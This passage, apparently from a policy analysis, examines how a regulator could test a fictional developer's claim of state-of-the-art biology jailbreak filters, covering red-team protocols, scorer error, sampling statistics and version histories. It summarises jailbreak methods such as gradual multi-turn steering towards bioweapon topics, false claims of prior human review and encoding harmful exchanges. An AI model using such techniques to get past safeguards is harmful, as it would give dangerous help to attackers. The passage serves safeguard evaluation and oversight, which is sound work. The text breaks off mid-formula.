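| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a real attack. The comparison is strong because every model faced the same attacks, requests and scoring. But the table counts a jailbreak that works in any one of the five areas, and Pellworth's claim is only about biology. In biology, the expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.5 may have a respectable biology filter even though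 it came last overall.

It may also have benefited from the scoring. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic scorer against human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 33 percent of the real successes in biology. If the scorer missed a third of the successes on every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent line. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 did reach the line. Still, finding no such jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the scorer missed 11 percent of real successes.

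FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. AISI announced one in February that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues accept that passing their test doesn't prove a model secure, but they argue that failing it proves a lack of state-of-the-art security, because other developers already run publicly described defences that stop the attacks in the test. The AI Office could run the test on Pellworth's September filters and interpret a failure the same way.

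The strong performers look much weaker under a different test. Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, with success rates of up to 88 percent, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. They led the conversation gradually towards biological weapons, while FAR.AI sent fixed prompts. Pellworth could therefore quote Cisco accurately to show that everybody fails, and the university researchers could quote FAR.AI just as accurately to show that some companies don't.

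### Grading the frameworks

Other studies compare what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve companies' policies without grading them.

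These grades can't show that anyone's filter works, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and they warn that companies may do more or less than they write. But signatories of the Code also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the grades are directly relevant to that claim. It is less clear which score represents the state of the art, since nobody has written the 54 percent framework, although every piece of it exists somewhere. If the state of the art goes beyond what leading companies already accept as best, 54 percent seems a fairer mark for it than 34. A regulator can also use rivals' commitments to answer a claim that something can't be done. Pellworth can hardly call detailed thresholds impractical if another company has published them.

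Stelling and colleagues, however, are wary of using comparison with other developers as a standard. Several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

### Why 2 percent may not beat 5 percent

If the raw results from August gave Pellworth an attack success rate of 2 percent, and Tarnbrook, a rival that is also fictional, reported 5 percent to the AI Office, Pellworth's lawyers would welcome the comparison.

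| | Pellworth | Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 of 500 (2%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Tries per question | 1 | 10 |
| What counts as a success | Any useful step towards a weapon | Only a complete, workable procedure |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two rates were equal, samples of this size would differ by that much only about one time in a hundred. But the rates measure different things.

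Tarnbrook's attackers had ten tries at each question. If every try had the same chance of success, 5 percent after ten tries works out at about 0.5 percent per try, a quarter of Pellworth's 2 percent. On the same assumption, Pellworth's rate would rise to about 18 percent if its attackers had ten tries. But if an attack always works on certain questions and never on the rest, extra tries make no difference, and Tarnbrook's rate is still the higher of the two. A regulator would need the result of each separate try to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

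The difference in scoring rules has the opposite effect. Pellworth counts partial help and Tarnbrook ignores it, so Tarnbrook's figure would probably rise under Pellworth's rule, though finding out by how much would require regrading the answers. Scoring errors also matter when rates are this low. The FAR.AI scorer wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes. With that error rate, a perfect filter would appear to fail about 2 percent of the time, so Pellworth's ten successes might all be scoring errors.

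Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that reported 89 percent success for a new jailbreaking method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method was judged on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the older method on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that using the same scorer for two systems isn't enough for a fair comparison. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the scorer is 80 percent accurate on each, yet it reports success rates of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

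To rank Pellworth's and Tarnbrook's safeguards, one body would have to attack both with the same questions, the same hours of skilled work and the same number of tries. It would have to grade all the answers by one rule, measure the scorer's errors separately for each company, and count wrongly blocked questions, as Scale AI does in its FORTRESS benchmark. It would also have to develop attacks against each filter from scratch. The university researchers built their template to beat Pellworth's filter, so using the same template on Tarnbrook's would make Tarnbrook's look stronger than it is.

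Existing benchmarks provide some of the parts of a common test. MLCommons has a shared jailbreak test that reports how far a system's safety falls under publicly known attacks. A small fall does not necessarily mean strong safeguards, because a system that answers dangerous questions without any jailbreak has little safety to lose. According to AISI (2026), a network of government AI institutes that includes the EU completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July. The AI Office could build a common test on that guidance more easily than on its own method, which every developer would contest.

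### Can only the regulator compare?

There is a good argument that the AI Office can establish what other developers' safeguards achieve, because it can ask every provider for the same records. Tarnbrook keeps its raw results, filter thresholds and full Model Report secret, for commercial reasons and because they would help attackers, so neither Pellworth nor the researchers can see them.

Outsiders can measure how often attacks on a rival's model succeed without the regulator's powers. FAR.AI compared four companies this way, using paid interfaces available to any software developer. But outsiders can't see protections that work behind the interface, such as account monitoring, or why one filter beats another. The regulator's powers are necessary to get that information and to make a reluctant rival take part.

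Pellworth would object that it can't fairly be judged by evidence it could not have seen. Some of the Code's wording supports this. The glossary defines a "similar model" by the information available to the signatory. A signatory that wants to treat another model as a safe reference point needs "sufficient visibility" into it, and must leave a wide safety margin where it lacks information. The definition of the state of the art isn't limited to information available to the signatory, and it leaves unclear whether a method that one company keeps secret is part of the forefront.

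The objection is a strong defence against blame but does little to support the claim itself. Suppose Tarnbrook's filter was far better on 1 September and nobody outside Tarnbrook knew. Pellworth would have made an honest mistake, but users who relied on its claim would be just as misled. The AI Office could find the claim wrong, have it corrected and impose no fine. Pellworth could have avoided the problem by writing "as far as published tests show".

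### Known, available and affordable

How much blame Pellworth deserves depends on what it knew, what it could have found out and what it could have done about it by 1 September.

A regulator would have to check Pellworth's own files to find out what it knew. FAR.AI announced its results on 29 July, almost five weeks before the release. If Pellworth's staff discussed them, they knew that two rivals had resisted 1,500 attacks. There doesn't seem to have been an agreed list of best practices for them to check their filters against. On 12 October, AISI was still setting out which technical practices developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them.

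Pellworth may not have read all the evidence available to it. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its report to frontier developers on request. Pellworth could also have paid for the same test to be run on its own filters and its rivals', since a nonprofit managed to run one. Weaknesses in its own filter were harder to learn about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. The lack of such a channel excuses a developer for not knowing about a weakness only if the developer had tried to provide one.

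Pellworth's case is most sympathetic on whether it could practically have installed a better filter. The strongest safeguards that Timm and colleagues tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, so a company that learned in late July that it was behind could not have caught up by September. Stricter filters can also block legitimate work. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. These are reasons for the AI Office to give Pellworth more time to install a better filter, but they don't make the existing one state of the art. Pellworth would have lost nothing by leaving out the phrase "state of the art", and little by withholding the riskiest biology answers until the filter improved.

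Pellworth's remark on 13 October that rivals' filters do no better is easier to judge. By then the company knew its own filter had failed, and it had had two weeks to look at the others. The AI Office should ask which tests Pellworth was relying on that day. If there were none, Pellworth was guessing, even if a common test later proves it right.

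## Test protocols and raw red-team results

Pellworth has published no details of the August test of its filters. Suppose the AI Office demands the file, which is fictional like the rest of the case, and learns that the test had two parts. In the first, a program put each of 500 prohibited questions to the filters once and got ten useful answers. This is the 2 percent rate that Pellworth's lawyers wanted to compare with Tarnbrook's 5 percent. In the second, five contractors from one firm spent 30 hours each looking for a universal jailbreak. They made about 3,000 attempts and reported finding none.

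The file contains the protocol and the raw results. An auditor who can only query the finished product sees neither. Owotogbe and colleagues call access to this material "outside-the-box" because it covers a developer's documents and internal test results rather than the model itself.

### What the protocol has to record

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. It then lists its safeguards, including whatever keeps them effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting the evidence or checking it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough and writes down why, so that others can criticise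 the reasoning.

A test protocol is part of the third step, but nobody can judge it without the first. Thirty hours of attack by a competent person may be a fair test of a safeguard meant to stop an impatient amateur, but a poor test of one meant to stop a funded group.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on the institute's principles and describes the attackers in detail. The table combines the paper's advice with the other entries a regulator would need, and shows Pellworth's invented protocol alongside.

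| Entry | What the protocol should fix | Pellworth's August protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who the attacker is, with what resources and aim | "Biological misuse" |
| Questions | How many, who wrote them, who has seen them | 500 for the program and 20 for the contractors, all written by the filter team |
| Skill | Each attacker's record of breaking safeguards | "Experienced" |
| Time | Hours per person, including preparation | 30 hours each |
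| Pay | What an attacker earns by succeeding | Flat day rate |
| Access | Accounts, tools, budget, knowledge of the safeguards | Ordinary accounts, no description of the filters |
| Adaptation | Whether attackers and defenders may respond to each other | Attackers may change approach; engineers patch the filters overnight |
| Scoring | What counts as a useful answer and as a universal jailbreak | Automatic scorer; complete answers to all 20 questions |
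| Stopping | When the test ends | When the budget runs out |
| Advance decisions | Which entries were final before testing, with a date | No date |

The test questions should cover each stage of making the weapon, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need, and the people who build the filters shouldn't see them. Pellworth's filter team wrote the questions used to test its own filters, so the filters may have done well because the engineers had tuned them on those questions.

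The Code lists qualifications for people who run evaluations, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. A virologist could meet that standard without having broken a filter, so the protocol should record jailbreaking experience separately. Pay matters because bored or comfortable attackers stop looking for flaws. Clymer and colleagues would give contractors a wage plus a bonus for the risk they uncover, pay members of the public only when they succeed, and exclude from the team anyone who owns shares in the developer. Pellworth's contractors earned the same whether or not they broke the filters, and their employer presumably hopes Pellworth will hire it again.

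Testers should have at least the resources and information that real attackers will have, including anything the developer plans to publish about its safeguards. Account bans complicate this. If Pellworth suspends testers' accounts as usual, the testers spend their time opening new ones, but if it doesn't, the test leaves out a real obstacle. Clymer and colleagues solve this by keeping the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding the time it would take to replace it. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

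Pellworth let its engineers patch the filters each night, which is realistic if they do the same after release. But the contractors attacked a slightly different version every day, and their report describes none of them exactly. The protocol should set how often engineers can patch the filters, and the file should show which build each attempt targeted.

### Scoring and stopping

Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives with its safeguards off. The developer therefore has to put the same questions to the model without safeguards, which also shows which questions it can't answer at all. If Pellworth 4 doesn't know the answer to 100 of the 500 questions, only 400 tested its filters, and the failure rate was 2.5 percent.

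The protocol must also specify whether testers know the right answers. A real novice doesn't know them and may lose weeks to a bad instruction. Testers who know the answers can tell when the model is wrong and press it for something better, which makes the test harder for the filter to pass. Clymer and colleagues compromise by using testers who don't know the answers but can submit as many as they like, one every five minutes. The number of hours testers take to find a jailbreak depends on which version of the test the developer ran.

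A worse problem is that Pellworth's definition of a universal jailbreak was stricter in August than in September. In August the contractors had to get complete answers to all 20 questions, but in September Pellworth accepted the researchers' template with complete answers to 41 out of 50. If the 20 questions had been a random draw from those 50, the template would have gotten complete answers to all of them less than 1 percent of the time, so the August test would almost certainly have missed it.

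Without a stopping rule, a developer can keep testing until it likes the result. Suppose a test of this kind has an 80 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A developer that commissions up to ten such tests, stopping at the first clean one, has an 89 percent chance of getting a clean report without improving its filter. Each report would accurately describe its own test. A regulator can detect the practice only if it knows how many tests were run, so the developer should number its protocols and file each one with someone outside the company before the test starts. The Code doesn't require this, but the AI Office is free to give more weight to a test whose protocol it received in advance.

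### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires evaluations, including red-teaming, to have "high scientific and technical rigour". Under the Code, developers should also test their safeguards under attack whenever their judgement that a risk is acceptable depends on those safeguards.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as they can be within the test itself. Evidence for it includes a large enough sample, graders who don't know which result the developer wants, figures for how often graders agree, and proof that the test questions weren't used in training. Pellworth does badly here because it relied on one automatic scorer and on questions that the filter team wrote.

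Test results have external validity if they are a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test differed from the real world. Pellworth's contractors had 30 hours each, while real attackers can take months and learn from one another. The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, which covers design, debugging and analysis as well as the attack. The AI Office would also have to establish that the contractors attacked the build that Pellworth released.

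A test is reproducible if someone else can follow the same steps and get consistent results. The first part of Pellworth's test is easy to reproduce, since anyone with the program, the questions and the old filter can run it again. The contractors' search is harder. Another laboratory can replay their 3,000 inputs, several times each because a model's answers vary, but that doesn't reproduce the thinking that led from one input to the next. The best it can do is hire people of similar skill for the same number of hours, which is possible only if the protocol recorded both.

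The Code also requires testing by independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and does not count evaluators as independent if they depend financially on the developer. A red-teaming firm that earns most of its income from Pellworth might not qualify. The developer must have qualifying evaluators' express permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests. This rule protects evaluators from a developer that wants to train its filter on their attacks, but it also means the developer might not have the raw results when the AI Office asks for them. Pellworth should therefore agree with its evaluators beforehand that they will keep the results and give them to the regulator.

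### What a summary leaves out

Even with an excellent protocol, Pellworth could have reported the results misleadingly. Its summary is a single sentence stating that the contractors found no universal jailbreak. Suppose the raw results show the following.

- On the last afternoon, one contractor built a template that got complete answers to 14 of the 20 questions. The budget ran out that evening.
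- The log marks 240 attempts as blocked because the system timed out before it answered.
- Attempts 2,611 to 2,790 are missing.

None of this makes Pellworth's sentence false, because the template missed six questions and so wasn't universal under the August rule. But a reader would assume the filters had held easily, when a contractor with another day might well have broken them. Pellworth also knew about the partial break before it called its filters state of the art, which bears on how much blame it deserves.

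The 240 requests that timed out never tested the filter. Counting them as blocked adds them to the total number of attempts, which lowers the success rate and makes the filter look stronger. A report that omits the total is worse still, because "twelve successes" could mean twelve in a hundred or twelve in ten thousand.

The gap in the numbering may have an innocent cause, such as a crashed laptop, or someone may have left out embarrassing attempts. A regulator can't tell from the contractors' log alone whether it is complete, and the same was true of the email agent's log in Zhao's example. But the contractors' attempts passed through Pellworth's servers, so a count of requests from their accounts would show how many attempts the log should contain.

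Raw answers also let someone else check the grading. FAR.AI's automatic scorer missed a third of the real successes in biology. If Pellworth's scorer missed the same share and counted no failures as successes, there were really about fifteen successes in the 500 answers, not ten. A biologist who spends five minutes on each answer can determine the number in little more than a working week.

### Three levels of disclosure

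Rules and proposals differ in how much of this a developer has to reveal. Under the Code, the Model Report must include all results of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how the developer ran and scored them and what access and resources the testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can later ask for a "sufficiently large number" more. The Code doesn't define "all results", but the phrase probably means scores and findings, not transcripts, since the Code covers inputs and outputs separately. Pellworth would have to report the 2 percent, and very likely the 14 questions too, because the Code also requires any individual transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. But Pellworth is the first to judge what is relevant.

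As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the article containing that duty, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The new article seems to omit the duty. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a detailed account by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists summaries of risk assessments and their results among the things large developers must publish, but no record that would let anyone repeat a test. It also notes that a new state office will have broad power to make rules and require further reporting, so New York could restore the duty without another statute.

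*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most demanding standard. It lists unredacted red-team reports among the evidence an internal auditor would need for reasonable assurance. These reports contain raw logs and detailed findings, with the specific attacks and the model's responses. The auditor would read the attacks, judge how serious the successful ones were, and check that the fix addressed the underlying weakness, not just one wording of the attack. That last check is the most valuable for Pellworth's overnight patches.

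| Standard | Who gets the material | What it would reveal about Pellworth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: results, five random samples per evaluation, more on request | AI Office | The 2 percent, the scoring rule and a few examples; the rest if the office asks | Applies to signatories |
| RAISE Act as first signed: enough detail to replicate the procedure | Whoever obtains the developer's records | Weak questions, pay and stopping rule; not necessarily the partial break | Apparently removed in March 2026 |
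| Gomez and colleagues: unredacted red-team reports | Internal auditors | All of it, if the log is complete | Proposal |

Internal auditors report to the company's board, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may not see an in-house team as impartial. Their proposal would still help a regulator, because a company that prepares complete reports for its auditors has them ready when the AI Office asks. Gomez and colleagues also warn that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than assurance about a company's systems or governance, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. Full test results are therefore very good evidence of how a model behaved when it was tested, but they may not hold against later jailbreaks.

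### What five samples can show

Suppose 1 percent of the outputs in an evaluation are failures, meaning dangerous answers that got past the safeguards. The chance that five random outputs include no failures is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, so a sample of five has only about a 5 percent chance of including one. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the AI Office would need a random sample of 299 outputs.

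| True failure rate | Chance that five samples include a failure | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Under the Code, the five samples are meant to help others interpret the results, not to estimate failure rates. They can do this reasonably well, because five transcripts are enough to show that the questions were very easy or that the scorer counted a polite evasion as a success. But if a developer argues that its five samples contain nothing dangerous, the AI Office should give that argument almost no weight.

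The table assumes a very large pool of outputs. With a small pool, the AI Office needs fewer samples but a larger share of the outputs. If a test produced 500 outputs and five were failures, the office would need to sample 225 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, so it is simpler to ask for all 500.

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If 300 independent trials all go well, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce such a clean run only about 5 percent of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate limit at that confidence level. A failure rate of 1 percent may be far too high for a product that receives millions of requests.

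### When attackers learn

These calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Pellworth's 3,000 attempts came from five contractors who made 600 each, and one person's attempts resemble each other. If Pellworth ignored this, it could claim 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 0.1 percent, because no attempt produced a universal jailbreak. Survey statisticians correct for the same problem when they interview many people in the same few villages. If the correlation between attempts by the same contractor is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that they all succeed or fail together, the usual correction makes the 3,000 attempts equivalent to about ten independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.1 percent to about 26 percent.

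Even the corrected figure assumes a fixed success rate, but an attacker's rate changes as they learn. Someone may fail 400 times while working out how the filter reacts, succeed on the next try, and then succeed on almost every question afterwards. An average over the whole period doesn't accurately describe either phase. Attackers who could adapt have repeatedly beaten defences that passed tests with a fixed list of attacks. The first part of Pellworth's test used a fixed list, so its 2 percent figure at best measures how well the filters handle people who ask once and give up.

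For determined attackers, the effort they need to succeed is usually a better measure. It accounts for learning because it includes the hours spent on failed attempts, and it can be compared with the effort a real attacker might be willing to make. A test in which nobody succeeds still gives only a lower bound on that effort. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate per hour of work, the contractors' 150 hours without one would support 95 percent confidence that finding one takes people like them at least 50 hours on average. But the rate isn't really steady, since the contractor who had reached 14 questions on the last afternoon was probably much closer to success than on the first morning.

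A regulator should therefore ask for a plot of the questions each attacker got answered against hours spent. A curve that levels off at three questions is reassuring, while one that is still rising when the budget runs out suggests that the test stopped too soon. An average, such as OpenAI's 229 hours per complete jailbreak in tests of its hacking filter, doesn't show this difference.

Effort has its own weaknesses as a measure because it depends on who is attacking, as OpenAI's tests showed, and an expert may already have tools that took years to build. The figure also reflects the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person posts it online, the next attacker only has to search for it. Clymer and colleagues account for this by letting red-teamers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, with the same budget as the attackers they represent, and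 by continuing the test for as long as the model is in use.

### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

A regulator can't tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable just from knowing that a jailbreak takes 50 hours. Clymer and colleagues connect jailbreak time to risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Their broad claim is that an AI assistant with its safeguards on does not add more than a stated amount of expected harm. They consider novice attackers who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

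The calculation begins with three situations: no assistant, an assistant with its safeguards off, and the assistant as released. The expected yearly harm in each is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people persist. The integral is just the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The risk that the assistant adds is R for the released assistant minus R for no assistant.

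The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q useful requests a week, so that r requests take r/Q weeks. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent getting around them for those r requests. The novice then reaches the same chance of success, only later:

p_released(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In an invented example, experts expect ten attempts a year. Of the people who try, 60 percent persist for 4 weeks, 30 percent for 12 and 10 percent for 40. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success with an unguarded assistant and 0.02 with no assistant. The average attempt lasts ten weeks, so its chance of success is 1 percent with the unguarded assistant and 0.2 percent with none. Over ten attempts, that makes 0.1 successful attacks a year with the unguarded assistant and 0.02 with none, so the assistant adds 0.08 a year.

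If the red team finds that attackers spend an extra week getting around the safeguards for every week's worth of useful requests, attackers progress at half the speed. Successful attacks then fall to 0.05 a year, and the assistant adds 0.03. The safeguards have removed more than 60 percent of the added risk.

The result changes if the whole delay comes at the start. Suppose attackers need four weeks to find a universal jailbreak and can then ask freely. Those who persist for only four weeks get nothing from the assistant, but those who persist for 40 weeks lose just a tenth of their chance of success. In this case, the assistant adds about 0.045 successful attacks a year. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, attackers no longer need the four weeks and the figure returns to 0.08. Pellworth's filters could be in any of these situations, and its summary of the August test doesn't indicate which.

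### Which inputs a regulator would have to check

The raw results supply only some of the inputs to this calculation. E(r) comes from the red team, and the AI Office can check it against the protocol, the progress curves and the grading. The unguarded assistant's effect on success and the number of requests a novice makes are estimated from tests of what the model can do. Experts estimate most of the other inputs: how many people try each year, how long they persist, how often they would succeed unaided, and how much damage a success would do.

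The risk estimate is proportional to the experts' figures for the number of attempts and the damage, so if either figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate is too. In the example, the most patient tenth of attackers account for 40 percent of the risk from the unguarded assistant, and hardly anyone has good data about such people. The AI Office should ask who the experts were, whether the developer paid them, how far they disagreed, and how much the estimate changes when it uses the most pessimistic expert's figures. The uncertainty doesn't matter much if the risk stays acceptable throughout that range, but if one expert's guess decides the outcome, the developer's result is essentially that expert's opinion.

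The model also has assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say some of them are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, though it might rise if a capable assistant encourages people who would never have tried alone. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false when attackers share jailbreaks. A third is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

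Response time is also part of the argument. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer fixes a dangerous weakness, or restricts access, within a month. They simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to do their work. Pellworth could use this to argue that taking eleven days did little harm. That may be right if its own numbers resemble theirs, but it doesn't excuse Pellworth for missing the 48 hours it had promised. Clymer and colleagues also say that a month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

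They call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so it would be a mistake for a regulator to approve or ban a product over a small difference in the result. The calculation also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests. In a dispute, it is mainly useful for showing which evidence is missing. A developer that claims its safeguards keep risk low has to assume something about each input to the calculation, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence behind each assumption. That evidence helps determine only whether Pellworth's protection was adequate, not whether its filters were state of the art.

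### Would raw results swamp a regulator?

Developers can reasonably object that nobody at the AI Office has time to read all the raw results. In one exercise with the UK institute, attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced over 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. At a minute per attempt, one person working full time would need about 17 years to read them. Biology transcripts also contain dangerous answers, so the office can't just hire temporary staff to read them.

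Pellworth's file is much smaller. One person spending five minutes on each of the 3,500 outputs could read them all in just over seven weeks. That is a lot of work for a routine check but not for a case that may end in a fine of millions of euros.

For larger files, the AI Office can sample. Suppose a test has 10,000 attempts, of which the developer's scorer marked 40 as successes. An official could read those 40 and a random 300 of the others in under 30 hours. If the official finds no missed successes among the 300, the scorer probably missed successes in less than 1 percent of the 9,960 attempts it didn't mark. That could still be almost 100 missed successes, more than twice the number the developer reported. Random sampling can therefore reveal a scorer that is badly wrong, but it is likely to miss a handful of serious failures.

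Targeted requests are better at finding results that would embarrass the developer. The office can ask for the attempts that the scorer rated just below a success, the work each attacker did on their last day, and everything the developer excluded from its totals, with reasons. These requests require little reading and cover the places where such results are most likely to be.

Both methods are much easier if the log is machine-readable, with a row for every attempt that gives its number, time, attacker, question, filter build, outcome and grade. The office can then run its own scorer over the whole file and have people read only the cases where the two scorers disagree. That could still be a lot to read, because a scorer that wrongly flags 2.3 percent of failed attacks, as FAR.AI's did, would produce about 40,000 false alarms in a file of 1.8 million attempts. Better tools will help. AISI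 has released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work, find the parts worth a close look and check their interpretation against the transcript. It was built for agents, so using it on a jailbreak log would take some adaptation.

The developer shouldn't choose the sample. It could first hand over the index of attempts with a digital fingerprint of each transcript, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The AI Office would then pick the row numbers, and the developer couldn't replace or edit those transcripts without detection. Officials can also use an index to find a bad result that a developer has hidden among a million lines. An official who sorted Pellworth's index by the number of questions answered would find the contractor's 14 out of 20 in the first row.

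## Version histories and independent re-testing

Pellworth's contractors spent August attacking filters that engineers patched every night, but customers only ever used the version released on 1 September. The August results are evidence about the released version only if someone can show that the tested filters were the same, or can list the differences and work out the effect of each.

Testing makes such mismatches likely because developers change the safeguards that testers break. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers got past early filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness. When the testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, the company reworked its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.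 This was the right response, but the testers' results therefore apply to safeguards Anthropic has since replaced.

### What can change under one name

A model's name is a poor guide to its version. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, the company has to explain that it will call the model released as GPT-5.5 "GPT-5.5 Thinking", to avoid confusion with the Instant model, and that there is no GPT-5.4 Instant. Even an exact name leaves out much of what determines whether an attack works. A developer can change all of the following without renaming anything:

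- the weights, by training the model further
- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation
- the filters and their thresholds
- the tools, such as a web search that lets the model look up a procedure it never learned
- the list of accounts that are exempt from some of the safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, verified security professionals can get hacking help that the safeguards withhold from other users, and the thresholds at which OpenAI acts against an account differ between its products and will keep changing. Two people using GPT-5.5 on the same day may therefore face different safeguards, so a test result needs to specify the product and the type of account as well as the date.

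### What a usable history records

A regulator needs to know when each change happened, exactly what changed, why, who approved it and what the developer retested afterwards. As an invented example, suppose the AI Office demands Pellworth's version history and receives these entries.

| Time (2026) | Change | Reason given | Approver | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, nightly | Input filter trained on that day's attacks | Contractors' findings | Head of filters | None |
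| 30 August, 18:10 | Output filter's biology threshold raised from 0.60 to 0.75 | Drug researchers complained about blocked answers | Head of product | None |
| 1 September, 09:00 | Filter build 4.0 released to all users | Launch | Chief executive | None |
| 17 September, 11:30 | 340 university accounts exempted from the output filter | Customer requests | Head of sales | None |
| 9 October, 16:40 | Build 4.1: input filter trained on the researchers' template | Researchers' report | Head of filters | Template on 50 questions: no usable answers |

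The entry for 30 August is the most damaging to Pellworth. Raising the threshold lets more answers through, so the contractors had tested a stricter filter than the one customers got. If the raw results include the filter's score for each answer, officials can estimate how much the difference mattered. Suppose 35 answers in the automated part of the August test scored between 0.60 and 0.75, so the test filter blocked them but the released filter would have let them through. If all 35 were useful to an attacker, the failure rate would be 45 in 500, or 9 percent, rather than the 2 percent in Pellworth's file. This is only an upper estimate, because the filter cuts answers off partway through and nobody can grade those 35 properly. But officials can calculate it in an hour without running the model.

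The entry also shows that a product manager loosened a biology safeguard two days before launch in response to complaints. The change may have been defensible, since blocking drug researchers has real drawbacks. But because nobody repeated the test afterwards, Pellworth will find it hard to cite the August test as its basis for calling the released filters state of the art.

Version histories can help developers too. If the researchers had used one of the 340 exempt accounts, their 41 answers would have been weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get, and Pellworth could have used the entry for 17 September to discredit the finding. But the researchers weren't on the list of exempt accounts.

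Pellworth said on 13 October that it had fixed the flaw. According to its version history, it had trained the filter on the template and then tested the filter on the same template. That is evidence that the template no longer works as written, but Pellworth doesn't seem to have checked whether a reworded version would work.

Each entry in a version history needs the old and new values, because a vague entry such as "Tuned biology filter" would have hidden the change of 30 August. Pellworth promised to act within 48 hours of confirming a jailbreak, so the time should include the hour. An entry should also state what share of users received the change, since developers often release an update to a small group first and may run two versions side by side for days.

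### Tying a result to a version

The digital fingerprints that can protect test transcripts from editing can also prove which version a result belongs to. A hash function computes each fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always produces the same number, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

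A release system would first compute a fingerprint for each component: the weights w, the system prompt p, the filters and thresholds f, the tools t and the exempt accounts a. It would then join these end to end (written ‖) and compute a fingerprint of the result:

V = h( h(w) ‖ h(p) ‖ h(f) ‖ h(t) ‖ h(a) )

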